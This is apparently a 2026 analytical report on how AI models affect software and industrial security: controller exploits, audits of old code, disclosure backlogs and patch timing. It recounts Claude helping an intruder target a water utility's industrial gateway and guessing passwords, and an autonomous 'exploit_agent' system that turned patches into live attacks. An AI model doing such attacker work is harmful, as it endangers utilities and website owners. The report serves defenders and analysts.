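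Forescout's Daniel dos Santos told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. A novice would probably have got no further than the crash.

Forescout's result looks much worse for attackers than the 90% that Frenos reported, but Forescout tested exploits and Frenos tested plans. An exploit fails if it gets any detail of a controller's memory wrong, whereas a plan can leave those details out. The models may also have differed. Forescout used Opus 4.6, which had done far worse than Mythos Preview in the Firefox test, so the result probably understates what the best models could do by September.

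Opus 4.6's level of ability is also no longer limited to supervised services. On UK AISI's short security tasks, which include figuring out how compiled programs work, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Even so, a successful attack on the WAGO controller would have required someone like Forescout's researcher.

Closed source still gives the manufacturer one advantage over attackers, since it can run the same models on the source code and fix the flaws they find. A manufacturer that doesn't do this leaves its customers worse off than if the code were public, because outsiders have a harder time finding and reporting flaws. Public code also has old flaws that nobody looked for.

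### Knowledge of the plant

An attacker who has fully taken over a controller may still have no idea what it operates. Sending a command to open valve 14 is easy, but it takes an engineer who understands the plant to know that the valve must never be open while a certain compressor is running. Help Net Security considers such knowledge the scarcest resource in industrial attacks and gives two Israeli cases from a second-quarter 2026 roundup of attacks.

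In one case, an intruder at a food producer set two valves in the refrigeration system to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder evidently understood refrigeration. The other case is ZionSiphon, malware meant to sabotage water treatment and desalination plants. An error in its check for the target made it delete itself instead. Even without the error, the function meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a settings file. Its developers had finished the code that spreads it through USB sticks but not the code that required knowledge of water treatment.

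A model can supply some of that knowledge. One of the nine Mexican government bodies breached in the winter of 2025–26 was the water utility in Monterrey. The attacker was looking for data to steal, not industrial equipment. Claude made up for the attacker's ignorance by identifying a gateway to the industrial network as an important target. When told to attack the gateway, Claude tried a series of likely passwords, but they all failed because the utility had chosen decent ones. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything beyond the gateway.

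Models may get further by using manuals. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* raises the concern that anyone determined enough can have a model read publicly available technical drawings and process manuals. General knowledge, such as what happens when liquid enters a compressor, is probably the easiest part for a model. But an attacker can't learn from a manual which pump a plant replaced last year, or what the operators did to keep the old one running.

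Such differences between sites mean that each serious attack has to be tailored to its target. But contractors standardise their work to save money, which makes the differences smaller than they might seem. The FBI found that several of the water utilities had similar network setups because the same kind of contractor had installed them, so an attacker who learned one setup could repeat the attack elsewhere.

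Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down before it becomes dangerous. These help most when they don't depend on a computer that an intruder can reach. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of any controller's commands. Electronic safety systems offer less certain protection. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and were discovered when they accidentally shut the plant down. Some of the Siemens controller models in the August advisory are built for safety functions.

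All these obstacles protect better against a carefully planned disaster than against clumsy damage. Forescout wrecked its controller by accident, and the people who locked the water utilities out didn't need to know how a treatment plant works. A careful spy might avoid a command whose effects are uncertain, but a vandal might send it to see what happens. AI makes it easier for vandals to get far enough to send such a command.

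### Hidden equipment and disconnected equipment

Owners often treat obscurity and isolation as the same protection, because either one normally keeps strangers away from the equipment. The difference matters when an attacker gets expert help. A scan will find a controller at an unlisted internet address, but it can't reach one with no connection to any outside network, however capable the AI model running the scan. To attack the isolated controller, someone would have to come to the site, trick an employee into carrying something in, or compromise a supplier who visits.

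Owners are often wrong about whether their equipment is connected to the internet. Many of the attacked water controllers were connected to cellular modems, which let staff or contractors check remote equipment without driving to it. CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or the contractors who assemble such systems may have installed modems that aren't in any record and that routine scans don't cover. A utility's network diagram could therefore show no internet connection even though a modem at the reservoir provides one.

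Complete disconnection isn't always practical, because engineers need measurements from distant sites. The agencies suggest protections that keep most of its benefit and still work when an attacker has read the manual. A one-way gateway is hardware that lets measurements out but lets nothing back in. Where staff must be able to send commands, the commands can go through a gateway that requires two proofs of identity, so that the controller itself is never directly exposed to the internet. Some controllers also have a key switch that blocks changes to the control program when it is in the "run" position. An engineer turns it only to make an update, which for a physical switch means going to the controller.

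Owners can keep details of their systems secret where secrecy has no drawbacks. A utility has no reason to publish its network diagrams, and an attacker without them may be easier to detect while exploring the network. But the utility should choose its other defences as though the attacker already had the diagrams.

Being able to run a system by hand helps when those defences fail. The FBI found that the harm to each water utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual control. According to OPB, Braham, a small Minnesota city, had its water back within hours because workers could run the system by hand.

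## Leaving old code and little-used software unaudited

A program that has run for twenty years without a break-in looks safe, so its owner has little reason to pay for an *audit*, a systematic search for vulnerabilities. *Legacy code* is old code still in use that often nobody fully understands or maintains. *Long-tail software* is the many programs that each have few users, such as small plugins and tools that companies write for themselves. People have trusted both because nothing had gone wrong, although few skilled people had ever looked for vulnerabilities in them.

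### What a quiet record is worth

Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 old programs contain a serious flaw, and that each flaw has a 95% chance of staying unnoticed because few people look. Nobody will then have found a serious flaw in 855 of the flawed programs or in any of the 100 sound ones. The chance that one of these 955 programs has a serious flaw is 855 in 955, or 89.5%. It was 90% before taking the program's record into account, so years without a discovered flaw are almost no evidence that a program is sound.

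Now suppose that skilled people search every program and miss a serious flaw only 5% of the time. Just 45 flawed programs keep a quiet record, alongside the 100 sound ones, and the chance drops to 45 in 145, or 31%. If p is the share of programs with a serious flaw and m is the chance that such a flaw goes unnoticed, the general formula is:

P(flaw | quiet record) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

The 90% is an assumption, but starting from 50% gives the same pattern. A quiet record then leaves the chance of a flaw at 49% if few people look and 5% if skilled people do. Waiting longer doesn't help much. Even if each flaw had a separate 5% chance of discovery every year, ten quiet years would only lower the 90% to 84%.

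A program's history without attacks was still useful for predicting future ones. While the supply of skilled attackers stayed about the same, a program that nobody had attacked last year would probably escape this year too. Owners who relied on this were predicting where attackers would look, and they were usually right. The prediction stops working once attackers can examine programs with little effort, even though the code is no worse than before.

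### Ptacek's forecast and the replies to it

In March 2026, Ptacek predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that AI agents would end the "scarcity of elite attention" within months.

Ptacek argues that flaws are seldom in the obvious security parts of a program, such as password storage. Researchers find them by following outside data through the dull code that handles it and looking for known kinds of mistake. A language model has already been trained on enormous amounts of code and the published catalogue of such mistakes. It does not get bored, and it can check its own work because an exploit either succeeds or fails.

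Ptacek's main evidence was a conversation with Carlini, who works at Anthropic. Carlini's team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated, high-severity vulnerabilities. They made the same short request about every file in a project, then had the model check each report it had written. Ptacek puts the success rate after this check at almost 100%. In Ghost, a popular program for running websites, Claude found a flaw that exposed the site's database to visitors without an account.

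Ptacek expected attackers to stop choosing targets carefully and try everything, including the routers, printers and databases in regional banks and hospitals. Some of this equipment is hard to patch because somebody has to drive to the site to do it.

None of the veteran researchers Ptacek consulted disagreed with the direction of the forecast, but two doubted parts of it. A friend at a large software company thought layered defences would keep flaws hard to exploit even after they became easy to find, and expected people who combine AI with specialised analysis tools to keep an advantage. The other, whom Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, agreed that agents would find working zero-days in practically everything, but expected them to be variations on published ideas. Many techniques have never been written down, and models may not be able to reinvent them.

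Both objections apply mainly to software that is already well defended. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026) points out that a browser's layered defences do nothing for a website whose own code gives strangers access to its database. Most break-ins don't need a sophisticated exploit. The blogger was more sceptical about the models, having once asked ChatGPT to find simple flaws in a project and received reports about files that did not exist, though that test was a couple of years old.

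In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked (sockpuppet.org)* (2026), a discussion of Ptacek's essay on the Linux developer news site LWN, one reader fairly complained that Ptacek had offered little evidence beyond a talk with an Anthropic employee. Another commenter, who handles reports on the security list for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), supplied some. The commenter said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the past year, and that the increase was AI-generated nonsense. Since January it had received five to ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to cope.

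### Old flaws in well-tested programs

A week later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview along with some of the flaws it had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines over the network by combining two mistakes in the code, one normally harmless and the other normally impossible to trigger.

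The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The more useful figure is the total for a thousand runs, which was just under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings.

A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, had escaped much heavier testing. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such libraries. The flaw appears only when a single video frame has thousands of times more sections than normal, which random testing is very unlikely to produce. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Still, FFmpeg's record was less reassuring than it looked, because despite real scrutiny, every tool and reviewer had missed the same unusual case.

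Experts had also examined Firefox for years. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Its examples of recent AI-assisted finds include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one.

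A flaw with a high rating may not be enough on its own to take over the browser. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a process with very limited access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla also doesn't normally build exploits to check whether a flaw is usable. The models' logs partly support what Ptacek's friend at the software company said. They record many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. All of them failed because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing each flaw separately.

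The Linux flaw called Copy Fail had the most immediate consequences. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with an AI tool that reads source code. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017 and lets an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. An attacker needs some access first, which is often easy to get on a shared server. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) calls it "the worst Linux vulnerability in years".

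Code Mastery Centre's *Copy Fail* (2026) quotes Theori as saying that the tool needed about an hour and one prompt. This leaves out some human work. Hackread's *9-Year-Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability “Copy Fail” Enables Full Root Access* notes that the tool started from a lead that Lee had supplied. The tool spent the hour searching one part of the kernel, after an expert had suggested where to look.

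Theori announced the flaw on 29 April, and UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) reports that a working exploit was public within 24 hours. On 30 April, CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used did not yet include the flaw, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. CISA had added it by 4 May, and NewMaxx's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), Public PoC for Linux Kernel LPE Across Mainstream Distros* (2026) also noted tests of the exploit outside the laboratory. This does not rule out undetected use of the flaw during the previous nine years.

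| | Age of the flaw | Reported effort to find it | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs, with dozens of other findings | None mentioned by Anthropic |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | About $10,000 for several hundred runs, with other findings | None mentioned by Anthropic |
| Firefox (oldest example) | 20 years | No price given | None known to Mozilla when it rated the flaw |
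| Linux, Copy Fail | 9 years | About an hour of scanning, after a human lead | Yes, within days of the announcement |

These are selected successes, so they don't show how often a search fails. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 places where outside data enters a program, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades and took full control of ten programs, or about one for every 700 attempts. At $20 per attempt, roughly the upper limit on the average cost of an OpenBSD run, taking full control of one program would cost about $14,000. A criminal group that wants a way into a popular program could afford that, but it is too expensive for an attacker targeting a program with few users.

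Attackers have so far used very few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and reports evidence of attacks on two of them. That is 0.45%, about a third of the 1.4% that Garrity found for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The figure may also be low because defenders heard about these flaws first, which was the purpose of looking for them. One of the two attacked flaws was the one in Ghost, an ordinary website problem of the kind that a browser's sandbox can't stop.

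### Programs with fewer than a thousand users

Security researchers, like criminals, have had little reason to study a program with a few hundred users. Large projects may pay tens of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious flaw, but small ones often don't even list a security contact.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities in 200 Chrome extensions (programs that add features to the browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users. They gave each extension's source code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which flagged 54 as possibly vulnerable. They checked all 54 by hand and confirmed 19, three of them with high severity. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 for each confirmed flaw and $90 for each serious one.

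Most of the 19 would have been awkward to exploit. Only two let one stranger attack another through the extension. For most of the rest, the attacker would first have needed to control the developer's own server or trick victims into attacking themselves. But control of the server was sometimes easy to get. One extension loaded instructions from a web address whose registration had expired, so anyone could have bought it and changed what the extension's users saw on other websites.

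Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks unprofitable at 2025 prices. At the 10 to 18 cents per infected machine that Herley cites, 1,000 victims would bring in $100 to $180. That barely covers the $90 search, even if the attacker reaches every user and spends nothing on checking false alarms or building the exploit. But a modest fall in the price of models would make the attacks profitable.

The test also probably undercounted the flaws. Nobody checked the 146 extensions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not flag, and that model was much weaker than the models of 2026. At least 9.5% of the extensions were vulnerable, and the true share could be much higher.

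More recent searches have found flaws in other specialised software. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists flaws in open62541, a library for communication between industrial machines, and in DHIS2, a system that health ministries use to collect patient and disease data. Models also found the possible new flaw in Forescout's controller test and the vulnerabilities in LessWrong's own code. These cases don't provide a rate to compare with the 9.5%, but they make it unlikely that browser extensions were unusually bad.

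### Whether flaws run out

If models can find flaws this cheaply, defenders might eventually remove them all. Mozilla wrote in its April announcement that "the defects are finite". Until now, an attacker could spend months on one part of Firefox, while Mozilla had to defend all of it with a limited number of experts. Cheap searches remove much of that advantage because Mozilla can search the whole browser. Mozilla had also seen no flaw that a top human researcher could not have found, so it did not expect models to uncover endless new kinds of flaws.

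The commenter from the kernel security list had a similar hope. He suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, which would mean the reports were clearing a long backlog.

Duplicate reports offer a rough way to test this. Suppose that two people search the same program independently and find 100 flaws each, with 50 in common. The second person found half of the first person's flaws, so probably found about half of all the flaws there are, which puts the total near 200. In general:

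total flaws ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

If only five flaws are in common, the estimate is 2,000. Frequent duplicates are therefore a good sign. The kernel list had begun to receive them every day for the first time. In Anthropic's public ledger, findings marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to about 1,650 in November.

The estimate will be too low because people who use similar models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Anthropic also updates its ledger in large batches, so part of the jump may only reflect the timing of those updates.

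Firefox has not run out of vulnerabilities yet. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the version released on 27 October fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that in November a newer model from a different company found 81 more. Some of these may be in code written since April, but Mozilla had been searching intensively for months with Mythos Preview and other tools, which probably missed many of them.

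It is hard to tell whether the number is falling. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group many of the bugs it found internally under one catalogue number and now publishes each separately. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, so each version contains fixes from a shorter period.

A program may still be flawed even if a good model scans it and finds nothing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If a model misses 15% of serious flaws and 90% of programs have one, a program with a clean scan still has a 57% chance of being flawed. The miss rate for real, unknown flaws could easily be higher than in a test. A second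 scan with a different model would help if it does not miss the same flaws.

### More findings than repairs

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it, and fixes have been much slower than discoveries. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find and fix flaws, and also searches open-source software itself. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of the public ledger on 2 November. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, 217 vulnerabilities were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, which puts the fixed share at about 4%.

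Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure for the same date, 629 repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this figure includes every reported flaw that a project has since released a fix for, even if nobody replied to Anthropic. It is probably the better measure of how many flaws are gone. The trend can be seen by comparing this figure with an earlier version of the dashboard, quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

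| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and projects patched about three. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

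Some reports in the backlog are invalid. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without independent checking, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 published by early November, the project had rejected 19, confirmed six, all low-severity, and had yet to assess nine. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may have more to fix.

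Anthropic's own figures are more favourable. The outside security firms it pays confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidates. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Every exaggerated rating takes up a volunteer's time. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because there were so many.

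People are also the bottleneck before the reports go out. By October, Anthropic had collected over 29,000 candidates, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them.

Organisations with paid staff have done much better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, but it needed code from more than 100 people. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Those issues may include wrong settings and other problems that are quick to fix, so the total isn't directly comparable with 629 open-source patches. Still, a company that owns its software can order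 its staff to repair it, which nobody can do with volunteers.

The ledger omits repairs that Glasswing's partners make in their own products, as Cornelißen notes, so VulnCheck's analysis probably understates what the project has achieved. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, both sets of numbers support the same conclusion on the narrower question of whether open-source maintainers can keep up.

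Better reports may speed up fixes. Cornelißen's own team used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checked each one, and reported it with evidence that the maintainer could reproduce. The projects have fixed 80% of them, far more than 12%, but they received only eight reports each on average, and the figures come from the team itself.

Another way to save work is to remove a whole kind of flaw at once, as Mozilla did when it redesigned the route out of its sandbox. Newer programming languages can also rule out many common memory errors. Neither method is complete. Mozilla says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of old code, and Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program written in one of these languages, in a part where the language allows its protections to be switched off.

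### Software with no one to repair it

Mozilla hopes to find every flaw, which helps only if somebody is there to fix them. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of all the vulnerable browser extensions, and only one replied and released a patch. The others may have been busy or missed the email, but at least one had let its web address expire, which suggests that nobody was maintaining the extension any more.

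A flaw in abandoned software may never be patched. When such flaws are easy to find, attackers benefit more than defenders, because an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has no maintainer to report it to. Publishing the flaw warns users but also shows attackers where to look. So an old program with active maintainers is usually safer than a newer one with none, even if models have found hundreds of flaws in the first and none in the second.

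An owner first has to know whether anyone still maintains a program. The date of the last security fix and the speed of replies to bug reports are better guides than the absence of known flaws. If nobody maintains it, the owner can remove it, replace it or cut it off from outside data. Removing an unused browser extension takes seconds, but replacing a hospital's laboratory system can take years, and until then the hospital has to restrict who and what can connect to it.

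A company that has the source code can also ask a model to write the missing patch. Models are increasingly able to do this, and OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with its 81 findings. But the company would still have to test the patch, install it and deal with whatever it breaks, which would in effect make the company the program's new maintainer. That may be sensible for a small tool the business depends on, but few companies could do it for all the software they use.

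The commenter from the kernel list expected that developers who publish a program and then disappear would have to either maintain it properly or stop offering it. Many hobby developers will probably do neither, and people will keep using their programs.

### New programs written by AI

AI also makes it easier to write programs, including many that will have one user and no maintainer. An office manager can now have AI write a booking system in an afternoon without being able to read its code. Such a program has no track record, and there may be nobody who would recognise a vulnerability in it.

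Even if AI-written code is better than human code, there may be so much of it that the number of flaws still grows. If programmers produced ten times as much code with half as many flaws per line, they would create five times as many flaws. Mozilla also warns that if AI makes large programs too complicated for people to understand, new flaws could appear at least as fast as models find the old ones.

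The blogger at jericho.blog counted 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days, almost four a day, in OpenClaw, a new AI agent program. This much-discussed count settles less than it seems to, because it covers a program that runs AI and doesn't measure the quality of code that AI wrote. OpenClaw was also fashionable, so many people were looking for flaws in it. The number of known flaws in a program, whether high or low, depends on how hard people have searched for them.

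The obvious remedy is to search new code before anyone relies on it. Mozilla planned to have models examine each change to Firefox as programmers submit it, and one reader in the LWN discussion argued that such checks would keep the backlog from building up again. Checking small programs can be inexpensive, since the 2025 test cost about $1.35 per browser extension. The office manager could afford that, but would still need to know that the check was necessary and have someone who could fix whatever it found.

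## Patching slowly and ranking flaws by past attacks

After a maintainer releases a fix, users still have to install it, and most organisations take weeks or months. A patch can break other software, so organisations have to test each one first, and there are too many to test all at once. They therefore install patches on a schedule and rank flaws to find the ones that cannot wait. Both practices worked because attackers ignored most flaws and needed time to exploit the rest. Schneier on Security observed in October 2025 that defenders had long taken this delay for granted.

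### How organisations decide what comes first

The most widely used ranking is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which grades severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a scorer answers eight questions about a flaw. Four of them ask how hard it is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how complex the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something first. Three ask how badly an attack would damage the secrecy of data, its accuracy and the availability of the system. The last asks whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If it does not, the score is:

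8.22 × V × K × P × U + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

V, K, P and U stand for the answers on network access, complexity, accounts and user action, and C, I and A for the three kinds of damage. Each answer has a fixed value, and scorers round the result up to one decimal place. The worst flaw of this kind has V, P and U at 0.85 and C, I and A at 0.56. If the attack complexity is low, K is 0.77 and the score is 9.8, rated critical. High complexity lowers K to 0.44 and the score to 8.1, rated only high.

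Flaw scores reflect attacker scarcity through their rating of attack complexity. Scorers rate complexity "high" when an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as having to first learn details of the particular target. A language model can do much of this preparation, though it does not remove the conditions. In TechRadar's *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier*, a director at the security company Black Duck argues that security teams used to treat high complexity, or the lack of a public exploit, as a sign that they had time to patch.

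CVSS measures severity, but many organisations also use it to judge the chance of an attack, which it predicts badly. Allodi and colleagues point to earlier research that found little correlation between the scores and the attacks that security companies observed. Scorers also disagree. In one case from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 02/21/2026* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, and the database VulDB agreed on five of the eight answers, but VulDB rated the damage to secrecy and accuracy low and NIST rated it high. The scores don't narrow the work down much either, since 34% of all flaws rank as high or critical, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*.

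The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, the association of incident response teams that also maintains CVSS, is meant to fill this gap. EPSS uses records of attempted attacks and facts about each flaw, such as its age, the product it affects and whether exploit code is public, to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A team might patch everything above 10% immediately and leave the rest for later. The training records reflect a scarcity of attackers because they show what past attackers chose to do when they could not exploit everything.

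Other teams start from the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* catalogue, which CISA set up in 2021. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it and the owner can do something about it. Federal agencies then have a deadline to fix it. Because a flaw is listed only after somebody has been attacked, the list can protect only later victims. It works well if attackers are few and move between targets slowly enough for the warning to reach the next target before they do.

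The catalogue is also incomplete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against machines it had deliberately left vulnerable. CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws, Garrity reports. Of the 241 flaws that CISA added to the catalogue in 2025, 39% dated from 2024 or earlier, according to security researchers at Cisco Talos. Either attackers were slow to exploit those older flaws or defenders were slow to notice the attacks.

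The last method is to patch on a fixed schedule. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and some other companies release theirs quarterly. Many organisations also have their own monthly or quarterly windows when they are willing to interrupt work to install fixes. If fixes arrive evenly over time, they wait an average of 15 days for a monthly window and about 45 days for a quarterly one. These delays are safe only if attackers usually need longer than that to exploit the flaws.

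### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so releasing one lets attackers locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. This is easy with open-source software because every changed line is public. With closed-source software, attackers have to compare the compiled instructions, which takes more work but reveals the same flaw.

An attacker needs more than a flaw's location to exploit it. A release may contain hundreds of unrelated changes, and maintainers often describe security fixes vaguely on purpose. The attacker has to recognise the change that fixes the flaw, work out how outside data could reach the old code, and build an exploit that works reliably on other people's machines. Few people could do all of this, and even they often needed days or weeks, a delay that slow patching depended on.

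Language models are good at the tedious work of reading many changes and guessing what each one was for, so vague descriptions of those changes protect less than they used to. Security researchers call a flaw that already has a fix an *n-day*, in contrast to a zero-day. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes an analyst at Google who thinks attackers may find it easier or more efficient to use AI on n-days than to look for zero-days. That would mainly hurt those who patch slowly, because an n-day is harmless to anyone who has installed the fix.

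### Times from patch to attack

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, has estimated for several years how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch comes out. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal web page, collects the results. A negative estimate means that the typical attack came before the patch.

| Period | Typical time from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
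| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | about −7 days |

The fall in time to exploit is real, but most of it happened by 2023, when language models were still poor at writing exploits, so AI can't have caused that part. The samples are also small. The 2023 figure comes from 138 exploited flaws, according to CybelAngel's *Time to Exploit Has Collapsed to 5 Days*. CybelAngel calls that figure an average, while xm4ch1ne describes the figures as medians.

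The average can also fall without attackers getting faster. Suppose that attackers exploit five out of ten flaws 30 days after the patch and the other five 20 days before it. The average is five days after the patch. If the split changes to three and seven, the average becomes five days before the patch, although attackers still take 30 days to exploit a patched flaw. A negative average therefore mostly reflects how many zero-days are in the sample. Faster patching can't stop those attacks, because they happen before a patch exists.

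Garrity's figures, from VulnCheck's data, are very different. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck counts many more flaws than Mandiant, a third of them in programs for running websites, and it measures time from publication instead of from the patch. Its sample is probably a better guide to ordinary risk, and Mandiant's to serious intrusions.

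How much a shorter delay matters depends on how fast an organisation patches. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which owners could take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If owners patch at a constant rate and reach 90% after 183 days, the share still unpatched after t days is:

0.1^(t/183)

The share of machines still vulnerable is 99% after one day, 94% after five days and 45% after 63 days. When the time attackers needed fell from 63 days to five, the number of machines they could hit as soon as they had an exploit roughly doubled. A further fall to one day would add very little. Slow patchers had already lost most of their protection before AI could build exploits. The further fall matters much more to a careful organisation that patches everything within three days, which would finish patching before an attacker who needs five days but not before one who needs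 only one.

Owners show little sign of having sped up in response. xm4ch1ne also collects figures from the security company Edgescan, in which serious flaws in web applications took roughly 48 to 76 days to repair, with little change over the years.

### An AI system that turned patches into exploits

In its September 2026 report on how attackers use AI, Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system that had been used this way, named exploit_agent. According to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026), exploit_agent monitored patches for popular web applications, compared the code before and after each one, drafted an exploit when it identified a likely flaw, and ran the exploit without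 waiting for a person.

Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed. The operator had connected it to several language models, some commercial and some running locally, so no single AI company could have stopped it by closing an account. The victims appear to have been mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests that some attacks succeeded, but the operator may have obtained some of that data with password-guessing scripts, which were also on the server.

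This is one system, and web applications are among the easier cases because their code is often public. Forescout's researchers had to help Claude for hours to adapt an exploit to a second industrial controller. *AI now hacks on its own* (YAC News, 2026) points out that a person built exploit_agent and chose its targets. Google adds that such systems leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. Still, exploit_agent did work that had required time and skill, which people who patched slowly had relied on, and it did this for every new patch to the programs it followed.

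Earlier, in late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before a fix existed. After the flaws became public, researchers at the security company Huntress and elsewhere used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign began that eventually hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors internet traffic, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. An organisation that patched monthly would probably still have been waiting for its next patch window.

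### A small share of a growing total

The strongest evidence for continuing to rank flaws is that attackers exploit so few of them. The French technology site Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), reported that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Citing VulnCheck, it said the share that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. If that is right, nearly 99 out of 100 patches could have waited without harm.

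When the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, about twice as many flaws are exploited. Cisco Talos counted 48,196 vulnerabilities in 2025, and an exploited share of 1.4% is about 675. The same share of 100,000 is 1,400. A security team's workload depends on the number of exploited flaws, so a team that could just keep up with urgent repairs last year would now need twice the staff.

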